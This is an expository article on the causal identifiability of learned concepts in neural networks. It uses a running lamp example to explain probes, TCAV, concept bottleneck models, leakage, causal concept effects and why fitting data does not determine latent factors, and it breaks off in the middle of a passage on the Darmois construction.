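# Causal identifiability of learned concepts: when a concept in a representation reflects an invariant generative factor

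## What does it mean for a learned concept to be an effect of a generative factor?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers before it gives an answer. Some of these numbers rise and fall with properties that people can name, and researchers label them accordingly, for example as a "brightness" feature or a "positive sentiment" feature. They usually choose the label because they have observed that the feature and the property vary together. But a feature that varies with brightness may respond to brightness itself or to something that tends to accompany it in the data, such as the size of the object. Researchers who study causal identifiability try to determine what data and assumptions would rule out the second possibility.

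Much of this research belongs to causal representation learning. In the field's founding paper, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues pointed out that in most work on causality, researchers have already chosen the variables, such as altitude and temperature, and ask which affects which. A network starts with pixels or text and has to find the variables.

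### From the world to the output

Take photographs of lamps. Each lamp has a size, a brightness and a position, and these are the generative factors, z: unobserved quantities that help to produce the data. A mixing function f, also unknown, turns them into the observed data x, here the pixels. An encoder computes a representation h from the pixels, and the rest of the network computes an output y from h. The whole chain is

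z → x → h → y

Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write the first link as x = f(z) + ε, where ε is noise and f may be nonlinear. In one of their examples, x is the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, and z is the biological processes that switch groups of genes on together. They place the causal relations among the factors rather than the entries of x, because changing a single pixel in an image, for example, rarely means anything. In a language model, x is the text, h is the activations at some layer, and y is the probabilities of the next word. It is much less clear what z should be, because nobody has a list of the true factors behind a sentence.

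People make two causal claims about this chain and often conflate them. The factor-to-feature claim is that changing something in the world, z, changes the feature, h. To test it, we change the lamp (or a simulator's settings) without modifying the network. The feature-to-output claim is that changing the feature changes the network's output, y. We test this by editing activations inside the network while the lamp stays the same.

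Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a network sorts lamp photographs by whether the lamp stands on the left or the right. Its representation may contain a feature that tracks brightness perfectly but does not affect the output, so the factor-to-feature claim is true and the feature-to-output claim is false. Alternatively, a feature mislabelled "brightness" may respond only to size and still strongly affect the output. Editing that feature would change the output every time, even though the label is wrong.

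The word "feature" adds to the confusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that researchers who study the internals of networks use it for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, whether or not that information corresponds to a factor in the world. Researchers in causal representation learning assume such factors exist and ask whether they can be recovered. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. This estimate is uncertain because they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to a level of causal strength, and an author who writes "encodes" may mean only that a classifier can predict the property from the activations.

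### Seeing, doing and imagining

Stating either claim exactly requires a structural causal model, which consists of a set of equations and a probability distribution for the noise. Each equation, called a mechanism, gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. A hard intervention, written do(z = a), replaces the equation for z with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. A soft intervention changes the equation for z without fixing its value. Conditioning on z = a selects the cases in which z happens to equal a, without changing any equation.

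*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses two dice to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. An observer records only the sum and the difference of the dice. Among throws whose sum is two, the difference is certainly zero, because both dice must show one. If the observer instead writes down "two" as the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is zero in one throw out of six, the same rate as across all throws when the sum is recorded correctly. The sum is therefore informative about the difference but has no effect on it.

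Conditioning and intervening can even lead to opposite conclusions. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. In this invented population, only resistant people show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom, so it looks effective in the records.

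The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which the short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out:

- Association, or seeing: how does observing one thing change what one should expect of another?
- Intervention, or doing: what happens if someone changes it?
- Counterfactual, or imagining: given what did happen in this case, what would have happened had something been different?

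A model that we can use to answer questions at one level also lets us answer questions at lower levels. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels, no matter how much of the same kind of data we collect.

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to a language model that refuses some requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, this association shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer, because the activations and the refusal might both depend on another concept that an earlier layer computes. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the feature-to-output claim holds for the prompts tested. The claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with is counterfactual, and it requires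 a model of what stays fixed between the actual run and the imagined one. The factor-to-feature claim has the same three levels, with the lamp in place of the activations.

### A feature with the wrong label

Let size, z₁, vary across lamps with mean 0 and variance 1 (in standardised units, so that negative values mean smaller than average). Let bigger lamps shine brighter:

z₂ = 0.8 z₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.

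Brightness z₂ then also has variance 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with size is 0.8.

Suppose a network has a feature that equals size, and a researcher finds that it correlates 0.8 with brightness and labels it "brightness". If the noise is Gaussian, lamps with a brightness of 2 have an average size of 1.6, so the feature averages 1.6 among them and the label looks right. If we instead use dimmers to set every lamp's brightness to 2, the lamps stay the same size, so the feature does not change under do(z₂) and still averages 0.

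A test that rejects every feature that responds to a change in size would reject the correct feature along with the impostors. Bigger lamps are brighter, so raising size by 1 raises brightness by 0.8 on average, and a feature that measures brightness perfectly rises by the same amount. Size does affect this feature, but only indirectly, through brightness. Intervening on both factors, do(z₁ = a, z₂ = b), and varying only a isolates the direct effect of size, because brightness stays fixed at b. The table gives the result for both features and for one that averages the two factors.

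| What the feature reads | Correlation with brightness | Change when brightness rises by 1 | Change when size rises by 1 | Change when size rises by 1, brightness held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Half size, half brightness | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The mixed feature is perhaps the most troublesome because its correlation with brightness is 0.95, which most people would accept as a success, yet it responds directly to size as much as to brightness. The last column clearly distinguishes it from the correct feature, even though their correlations with brightness are nearly the same.

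In this toy world, one could instead hold brightness fixed by conditioning, which means comparing large and small lamps that are equally bright. This works because the feature depends on nothing besides size and brightness. If it also depended on an unrecorded third factor, such as the lamp's make, large and small lamps of equal brightness might differ in make too, and the comparison would mix the effect of make with the effect of size.

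*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) introduced a measure of the factor-to-feature relationship, the interventional robustness score, and reported that it revealed weaknesses in learned representations that earlier checks had missed. The score can be estimated from observational data. This is consistent with the result about levels because the paper also assumes a causal account of how factors produce data and features, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of interventions from observational data.

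The lamps also illustrate the counterfactual level. A lamp with size 1 and brightness 1.1 must have a noise term of 0.3, because 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the same lamp had been size 2, its brightness would have been 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. An experiment that made all lamps size 2 would give only the average brightness, 1.6. Calculating 1.9 requires both the equation and the individual lamp's noise term.

### What identifiability promises

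The discussion so far assumes that the factors are known. In practice, a researcher has x and a trained model, and many models may fit x equally well. The factors are identifiable if all models in a given class that fit the data have the same factors, up to a stated ambiguity.

Moran and Aragam make the ambiguity precise. If factors z and a mixing function f fit the data, then for any invertible transformation m, the factors m(z) and the mixing function f ∘ m⁻¹, which undoes m and then applies f, produce exactly the same data. If f ∘ m⁻¹ and the distribution of m(z) also satisfy the researcher's assumptions, no amount of data can distinguish the old factors from the new ones. The ambiguity is the set of all such transformations m. Without assumptions, it contains every invertible m, so a good fit alone doesn't identify the factors. Researchers add assumptions or new kinds of data to try to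 shrink this set.

How far it shrinks determines the grade of identifiability. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, distinguish four:

- Block-identifiability: a group of factors, such as size and brightness together, is separate from all the others, but inside the group any invertible scrambling may remain.
- Block-affine identifiability: the same, except that the scrambling can only be linear, plus a shift.
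- Elementwise identifiability: every factor has a coordinate of its own, up to relabelling and an invertible rescaling of each. The coordinate for size might be the exponential of size, for example.
- Affine identifiability: as elementwise, but each rescaling can only stretch, flip or shift.

Affine identifiability implies both elementwise and block-affine identifiability, and either of these implies block-identifiability. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe block-identifiability as weaker but often more realistic.

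In terms of the table, block-identifiability for size and brightness permits the half-and-half feature. Elementwise identifiability excludes it, so it amounts to the strict form of the factor-to-feature claim, in which the feature changes when its own factor changes and other factors affect it only through that factor. The guarantee holds only under the theorem's assumptions and for the range of factor values it covers.

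Even elementwise identifiability does not determine the causal graph. Moran and Aragam separate statistical identifiability, which concerns the factors, from causal identifiability in a narrower sense, which concerns the causal graph among them. In the lamp example with Gaussian noise, the reversed model, in which size equals 0.8 times brightness plus noise of variance 0.36, gives exactly the same joint distribution of size and brightness. Someone who had recovered both factors perfectly could not tell from these data whether making a lamp bigger would make it brighter, and so could not predict whether the correct brightness feature should move by 0.8 or not at all.

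Identifiability also doesn't tell us what to call a factor. If factors are identified only "up to relabelling", some coordinate is brightness, for example, but we don't know which one, and a person must attach the word using labels or other outside information. The word itself may be ambiguous. Moran and Aragam observe that "size" can mean physical size, file size or the size of a population. A factor can also be identifiable even if no word for it exists.

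Experiments where the true factors are known often use two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each true factor to one learned coordinate and averages the correlations. It can therefore be high for mixed features, like the one in the table, when the factors are correlated. R-squared is the share of a true factor's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates can predict. In a simulation with three factors, Yao and colleagues obtained R-squared values of about 0.86 and 0.87 for the two factors their method should recover and 0.07 for the one it should not.

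### Three things called invariant

The two recoverable factors in that simulation differed from the third in that their distribution stayed the same between datasets. Researchers call this invariance, but they also use the word for two other things.

An invariant mechanism is an equation that stays the same across environments, which are settings or datasets with their own distributions over the same factors. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes differ between the countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too, but the way altitude produces temperature should be nearly the same in both. The rule for predicting altitude from temperature is not stable in this way. Similarly, in a second lamp catalogue where size has variance 4, the equation for brightness still has the coefficient 0.8. But the correlation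 between size and brightness rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the best coefficient for predicting size from brightness rises from 0.8 to 1.10.

An invariant factor keeps its value or its distribution whether or not its mechanism changes. Two photographs of one lamp, taken before and after someone turns the dimmer, share the same value of size. Two collections of lamps, one with dimmers fitted at random, share the same distribution of size. In the second catalogue above, the mechanism for brightness is invariant, but neither factor is. Yao and colleagues stress that this kind of invariance can help to recover factors even when no causal intervention produced it, although learning the causal graph usually requires more than invariance.

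Finally, an invariant feature is one that is the same in every model that fits the data, apart from the permitted relabelling and rescaling. Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability in these terms. This sense compares models, and there may be only one environment. The feature itself can vary enormously between lamps and between catalogues. It can also be mislabelled. If every model that fits the photographs contains the same size feature, that feature is invariant in this sense even if someone wrongly calls it "brightness".

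## What do concept models built on correlations establish?

When a feature has the wrong name, the name usually comes from labelled data. A researcher collects inputs that have a property and inputs that lack it, then looks for a pattern in the network's activations that separates the two groups. Most concept-based methods start this way. Some then only measure how well the pattern predicts the label, while others measure how the network's output depends on it or rebuild the network so that the output must depend on it. None of these steps checks whether the pattern responds to the property itself.

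### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a network that has already been trained. To probe for brightness, we run labelled photographs of lamps through the network, record the activations at one layer, train the probe to predict "bright" or "dim" from them, and test it on new photographs. High accuracy establishes only an association between the activations and the label. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) calls it a prevailing misconception that knowing what a model encodes tells us what it uses to make predictions.

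Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a link to the output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, so it is simply the direction of a linear probe.
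3. For each photograph of a class, such as zebras, compute S = ∇s(h) · v, where s(h) is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations h. S is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly along v.
4. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

A TCAV score of 1 means that a small step along v would raise the zebra score for every zebra photograph, but it doesn't show by how much, because it uses only the sign of each change. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with new random photographs and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

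The researchers tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have relied on the rest of the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched this rough ground truth. In this experiment, however, the researchers could isolate the concepts. They shuffled all the pixels outside the captions in the pictures they used to make the caption vectors, so nothing that usually accompanies a caption could affect the vectors. Concepts are harder to isolate in photographs from a search engine. When the researchers made a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to it, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties.

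TCAV therefore gives some evidence that the feature affects the output, at least for small changes, but the feature's name still rests on correlation. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) lists TCAV among the most prominent approaches to explaining models through concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the network instead of searching for them afterwards. Each training example has an input, labels for a list of concepts, and a task label. One part of the network, the concept predictor, predicts the concepts from the input. Another, the task predictor, predicts the task label from those predictions alone. In their medical example, the network grades the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray, using ten concepts that include bone spurs and a narrow joint space. In the other example, it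 distinguishes 200 bird species using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of a concept predictor that has already been trained. In joint training, both predictors learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors.

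The two scores, concept accuracy and task accuracy, both compare predictions with labels on held-out data. With the bottleneck, task accuracy stayed close to an ordinary network's. On the X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-grade scale, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. On the birds, it chose the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5%. Its error rate on bird concepts was about 3%, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network.

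By 2025 the original design had become a baseline for newer ones, many of which address its need for concept labels. A common solution is to use a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to label whether each concept is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human annotations. On bird photographs, the best model achieved 97% precision and 90% recall. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, the widely used model CLIP achieved only 32% and 30%, possibly because such pictures differ from its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compared ten bottleneck designs on six properties, including protection against leakage and robustness to small input changes, and found none that had all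 six.

### Detectors that use a companion of the concept

Confounding is possible even when a layer contains a direct signal for the concept. Suppose that a layer represents a lamp's size exactly, h₁ = z₁, but its brightness only with some error, h₂ = z₂ + error, where the error has variance 0.36. Let brightness again be 0.8 times size plus noise of variance 0.36. We now have two equally good estimates of brightness: 0.8 h₁, which misses the noise, and h₂, which contains the error. With Gaussian noise and error, the best prediction is their average:

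ĉ = 0.4 h₁ + 0.5 h₂

This prediction has a correlation of 0.91 with true brightness, compared with 0.86 for h₂ alone. A probe trained for accuracy will therefore give weight to size, and more data from the same catalogue will only bring that weight closer to 0.4. If we replace a lamp with one that is bigger by 1 and use a dimmer to keep the brightness the same, the predicted brightness rises by 0.4. If we raise the brightness by 1 and leave the size alone, the prediction rises by only 0.5.

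The labels can encourage this. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. A network can predict these labels perfectly by recognising the species from any part of the bird and giving its usual wing colour. In one study that Sinha and Zhang review, bottleneck models still predicted a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that showed it. In another, maps of which pixels mattered for a concept included irrelevant background.

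Those predictions may well be correct. A birdwatcher who sees only a crow's head will also say that its wings are black. But such a prediction is inferred from other evidence, and it will be wrong for a crow with white wings. As Koh and colleagues acknowledge, measuring concept accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem if the held-out birds have the same skew.

### Concepts that carry extra information

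Leakage occurs when the number that stands for a concept also contains other information that helps with the task. Suppose a bottleneck model has "bright" as its only concept and predicts whether a lamp fits in a certain box. The model could output 0.9 for large bright lamps, 0.7 for small bright lamps, 0.3 for large dim lamps and 0.1 for small dim lamps. If we count everything above 0.5 as bright, every concept prediction is correct. But the task predictor can also recover the lamp's size from the exact number and use it to predict the fit correctly every time. To a person inspecting the model, the prediction will appear to depend on brightness alone.

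Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies celebrities as male or female and uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team visible in the photograph. To measure leakage, they rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task, weakest first. For the first concept, the first two, and so on, they train one linear classifier to predict the task from the true labels and another to predict it from the model's predicted values. If the classifier using the predicted values does better, those values must contain information that the labels lack. The leakage score averages these advantages and has a maximum of 1.

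On the celebrity photographs, a bottleneck model with human-made labels scored 0.41 for leakage. A version that used CLIP in place of human labels was better at the task (0.99 against 0.95) but much worse at the concepts (0.41 against 0.75), on scales where 1 is perfect. Its leakage was 0.53, and that of another version, with labels from a different vision-language model, was 0.92. Leakage also varied a lot between tasks. With human labels, it was only 0.18 for the coloured shapes and 0.10 for the birds. The score may somewhat overstate the problem because the true labels are yes or no while the predictions are graded, so some of the predictions' advantage could come from legitimate detail, such as how bald a person is.

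One explanation that Sinha and Zhang report is that the list of concepts is too short for the task, so training for task accuracy favours concept values that carry the missing information. A side channel, which is a direct path from the input to the task predictor, can carry that information instead, but Koh and colleagues point out that it can also carry information about a concept, and then nobody can cleanly change that concept alone.

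### What a correction by hand changes

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite the value, and the task predictor recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values of two concepts, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Researchers call this an intervention. The radiologist changes a number inside the model, between the representation h and the output y, without changing the knee, and learns how the rest of the calculation depends on that number. In a bottleneck model this feature-to-output claim holds by construction, because the task predictor has no other input. Koh and colleagues state that they study changes to the predicted concept, not to the real one. In their hypothetical example, a model grades arthritis from swelling.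 Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade because swelling and arthritis are correlated, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Whether correcting a predicted concept helps depends on how closely the model's value matches the concept it is named after. In one joint model, the researchers set λ so low that task accuracy dominated training. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the error rose slightly, because the task predictor had learned to use values that were not well aligned with the true concepts.

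### Changing the concept in the input

To find out whether a concept affects a classifier, one can change the concept in the scene and run the classifier again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept C, which is either present (1) or absent (0), on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

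Here x is an image, and E is the average over images from a given process that turns concepts into pixels. The correlational baseline uses the same formula without the do-operator. It is the average output for images that happen to contain the concept minus the average for those that don't.

They first used pictures of a single bar, and the task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but they could make it as good a clue as they liked by choosing how many bars of each kind were red. Because they generated the pictures themselves, they could redraw every bar in the other colour and measure the true effect of colour. In a second dataset, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The table gives some of their results.

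| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | True causal effect | Difference without intervening | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (concept: red) | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms (concept: pasted object) | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

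The 0.21 in the first row comes from the correlation between colour and orientation in the dataset. If the two kinds of bar are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignores colour will answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. Any accurate classifier would show this difference.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They suggest that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV. This is a fair criticism of anyone who interprets 1.0 as a large effect. But a TCAV score is the fraction of pictures in which moving along the concept's direction raises the class score, and its neutral value in the significance test is 0.5, so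 the TCAV scores in the last column of the table are not in the same units as the other columns. A direction that raises the score for "horizontal" by a negligible amount in every picture would also produce 1.0.

Nobody can redraw the scene in an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the most biased bars, one version of this method estimated the effect at 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but another gave 0.30. The generative model learns from the same confounded data as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, and they don't guarantee that its estimates are right. Their definition of the effect also assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts.

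The causal concept effect covers the whole chain from the factor z to the output y. To test the factor-to-feature claim alone, we can apply the same formula to a concept detector instead of the final classifier, and measure how much the predicted brightness changes when we change only the lamp's size. For the probe above, it changes by 0.4 per unit of size, while for a correct detector the change would be 0.

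### Tests on counterfactual texts

An average effect can be zero because the concept raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) therefore measured effects on individual texts. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same, which turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Other workers checked the edits, and for 99% of them the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The individual causal concept effect is the difference between a classifier's outputs for the original and the rewritten review, and a good explanation method should predict it.

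Most of the methods tested, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline, though two others tied with it on some measures. The baseline looks for another real review whose aspects match those of the rewritten review and uses the classifier's output for that review instead. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which had predicted labels for all four aspects and the direction of the change, while TCAV had neither. Still, the baseline's success suggests that holding the other concepts constant matters more than detailed access to the network's internals.

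Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They also prove a related result, that a method using only observed data cannot always be order-faithful. For any such method, adding an unobserved common cause to the process that generates the texts can leave the observed data unchanged but reverse the order of two effects for some model. The method gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Methods that compare texts with approximate counterfactuals avoid this problem, but the proof assumes that the approximations give the right output on average.

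In practice, the results depend on the quality of the rewritten texts. Gat and colleagues instructed a language model to change one concept in each text while holding its confounders fixed, and found that this method explained classifiers well on the restaurant reviews. But a language model asked to describe the food more negatively may also make the whole review sound angrier.

Toker and colleagues deal with this by generating the original texts as well. They define a structural causal model whose variables are concepts, such as a job applicant's race and qualifications, and have a language model turn the values into a CV. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, keep all the noise terms fixed and generate the text again. This gives exact effects for three invented settings: medical diagnosis, CV screening and the prediction of workplace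 violence. Across five models, the best explanation methods were again those that match texts with similar ones, but even these left considerable room for improvement. The researchers also found that some language models, such as GPT-4o, hardly changed their answers when demographic concepts changed, possibly because of their training.

The two benchmarks define the effect of a concept differently. The crowdworkers held every other aspect fixed, so they measured a direct effect. Toker and colleagues let a change in one concept affect the concepts downstream of it, so they measured a total effect. An explanation can therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. The newer benchmark gives exact effects, but only for texts that its own process generates, and real CVs are produced in other ways.

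### A causal graph on top of a correlational encoder

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts in a causal graph, whereas an ordinary bottleneck model connects every concept directly to the task. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each concept from the input. Proceeding from causes to effects, the model then calculates each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that depend on the encoder's output.

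They obtain the graph with an algorithm that searches the concept labels for dependencies. When the data don't determine the direction of a connection, a language model with access to background documents sets the direction or deletes the connection. For one test network with 17 true connections, this second step reduced mistakes from 17 to 7. For the largest network, with 66 connections, it corrected none of the 22 mistakes.

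In their experiment with coloured digits, the task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. All odd digits were green in training, but in the test the even digits were green. Every model, including the causal one, failed at first because its encoder had picked up the link between colour and parity. When the researchers then gave each model the correct digit, the causal model's accuracy improved the most, rising to about 90%. The search algorithm had found a connection between colour and parity, but the language model had deleted it from the graph, so the causal model no longer used colour as a direct input when calculating parity. The other models kept the connection.

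The 90% result shows that the model makes good use of the correct digit when given it. It is not evidence that the model can recognise digits under the new colours, because the digit already determines whether the answer is odd or even. The result is not 100%, perhaps because the weights in the graph still depend on the encoder and therefore on the image.

De Felice and colleagues also built a hiring example in which attractiveness affects the decision only through a biased "qualified" label. When they held that label fixed, the causal concept effect of attractiveness on the decision fell to zero in their model. It remained between about 12% and 22% in three ordinary bottleneck designs, because those models also connect attractiveness directly to the decision. Here too, they changed the model's own value for the concept, so the result describes the model's calculation.

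A graph also changes how corrections spread. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) points out that correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck leaves all the others unchanged, even though correcting a patient's record to show that they smoke, for example, should raise the predicted probability of lung cancer. Chen and Zhao want to compute the distribution of all concepts for a given image after an intervention on one of them, which requires knowing how probable the image would be after the intervention. If the listed concepts were the only causes of the image, the usual relation between concepts and image would still hold, and the calculation would be possible. Images normally have other causes too, so Chen and Zhao approximate the distribution by multiplying the neural network's prediction by the prediction from the graph.

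They assume that the graph is known, that no hidden variable affects several concepts, and that the concepts contain everything in the image relevant to the task. On familiar data, their model was about as accurate as its competitors. On altered images, where the encoder is less reliable, it made substantially better use of corrections.

Whether a correction should count as an intervention is debatable. A doctor who tells the model that a patient has lung cancer reports a fact, and that fact makes it more likely that the patient smokes. Updating on the fact is conditioning, which also carries information from effects back to causes. Both causal designs instead treat the correction as do(cancer), which changes only what lies downstream. This discards some information but prevents the correction from spreading along correlations that may not hold elsewhere.

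The graph therefore repairs the steps from concepts to other concepts and to the task, but not the step from the image to the concepts. If the number labelled "digit" actually depends on colour, the model will still pass it along the digit's arrows. De Felice and colleagues don't claim to recover the true equations, and they warn that the encoder may fail on unfamiliar data and cause the rest of the model to fail too.

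### When correlation is enough

Many users of these models can reply that they only want good predictions. A hospital that grades next month's X-rays with the same machines and similar patients can use swelling to predict arthritis whether or not swelling causes it. The lamp probe supports this reply. Including size raised the probe's correlation with brightness from 0.86 to 0.91, so removing size for the sake of causality would have made the predictions worse.

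The probe's advantage lasts only as long as size and brightness stay related. In a new catalogue with randomly set dimmers, where brightness has the same spread but no relation to size, the probe's correlation with brightness falls to 0.71, while the plain measurement h₂ stays at 0.86. In a similar test with birds, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network chose the wrong species 63% of the time, and a jointly trained bottleneck model 48% of the time. The concepts helped even without a causal guarantee, because several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that other concepts or other changes might not bring the same benefit.

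A user who relies on a concept's name needs more than good predictions. If an electrician used the lamp probe to test a dimmer, the reading would change by only half as much as the brightness. Swapping in a bigger lamp of the same brightness would also raise the reading, just as turning up the dimmer would.

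## Why does fitting the data not determine the factors?

The lamp probe gave weight to size because size helped it predict the labels. Training a model without labels does not ensure that it will separate size from brightness. If a model can rebuild every photograph from a handful of numbers, those numbers must contain the lamp's size and brightness, but the model need not have a separate number for each. The same information can be arranged in infinitely many ways, and they all fit the data equally well.

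### Turning the axes

Take a catalogue in which size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both new coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. Yet each is correlated with both true factors, at about 0.71 in absolute value.

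A decoder, the part of a model that converts the numbers back into a photograph, can undo the turn before it draws anything. A lamp with size 1 and brightness 1 has u₁ = 1.41 and u₂ = 0. The decoder computes size as (1.41 − 0)/√2 = 1 and brightness as (1.41 + 0)/√2 = 1, and draws the same picture as before. It can undo a turn by any other angle in the same way.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, which explains many measurements as weighted sums of a few hidden factors plus noise. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an intuitive reason for it. Means and covariances describe Gaussian data completely, and n variables have only about n²/2 different covariances, too few to determine the n² unknown weights.

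Factors that are not Gaussian are easier to identify from weighted sums. If size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between two limits, the lamps fill a square. After a 45-degree turn, the square stands on one corner, and a lamp with an extreme u₁ must have a u₂ near zero, so the new coordinates are dependent. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, though independence doesn't determine their order, sign or scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this independence to recover the factors, but its guarantee covers only weighted sums, and a photograph is not a weighted sum of size and brightness.

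### What a decoder can absorb

An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which computes a short code from the input, and a decoder d, which rebuilds the input from the code. Researchers train the two together to make d(g(x)) as close to x as possible. The ambiguity that Moran and Aragam describe for factors and mixing functions applies to these two halves as well. If the encoder ends with an invertible remix m and the decoder begins by undoing it, the reconstruction stays the same for every input:

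d(m⁻¹(m(g(x)))) = d(g(x))

The only limit is whether the networks are flexible enough to compute m and its inverse.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also assumes a distribution for the code, called the prior, which is usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. This rules out remixes that change the distribution, such as stretching one coordinate, but not rotations, which leave it unchanged. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem remains for any single fixed prior.

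### Independence is too weak

Nonlinear ICA is the problem of recovering independent factors when the mixing function may be any smooth invertible function. Georges Darmois published a construction in 1952 that shows why independence alone does not determine the factors, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999.

The construction is easy to follow with the correlated lamps, where brightness is 0.8 times size plus noise of variance 0.36. For each lamp, compute the share of lamps of the same size that are dimmer:

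v = P(brightness < z₂ | size = z₁)

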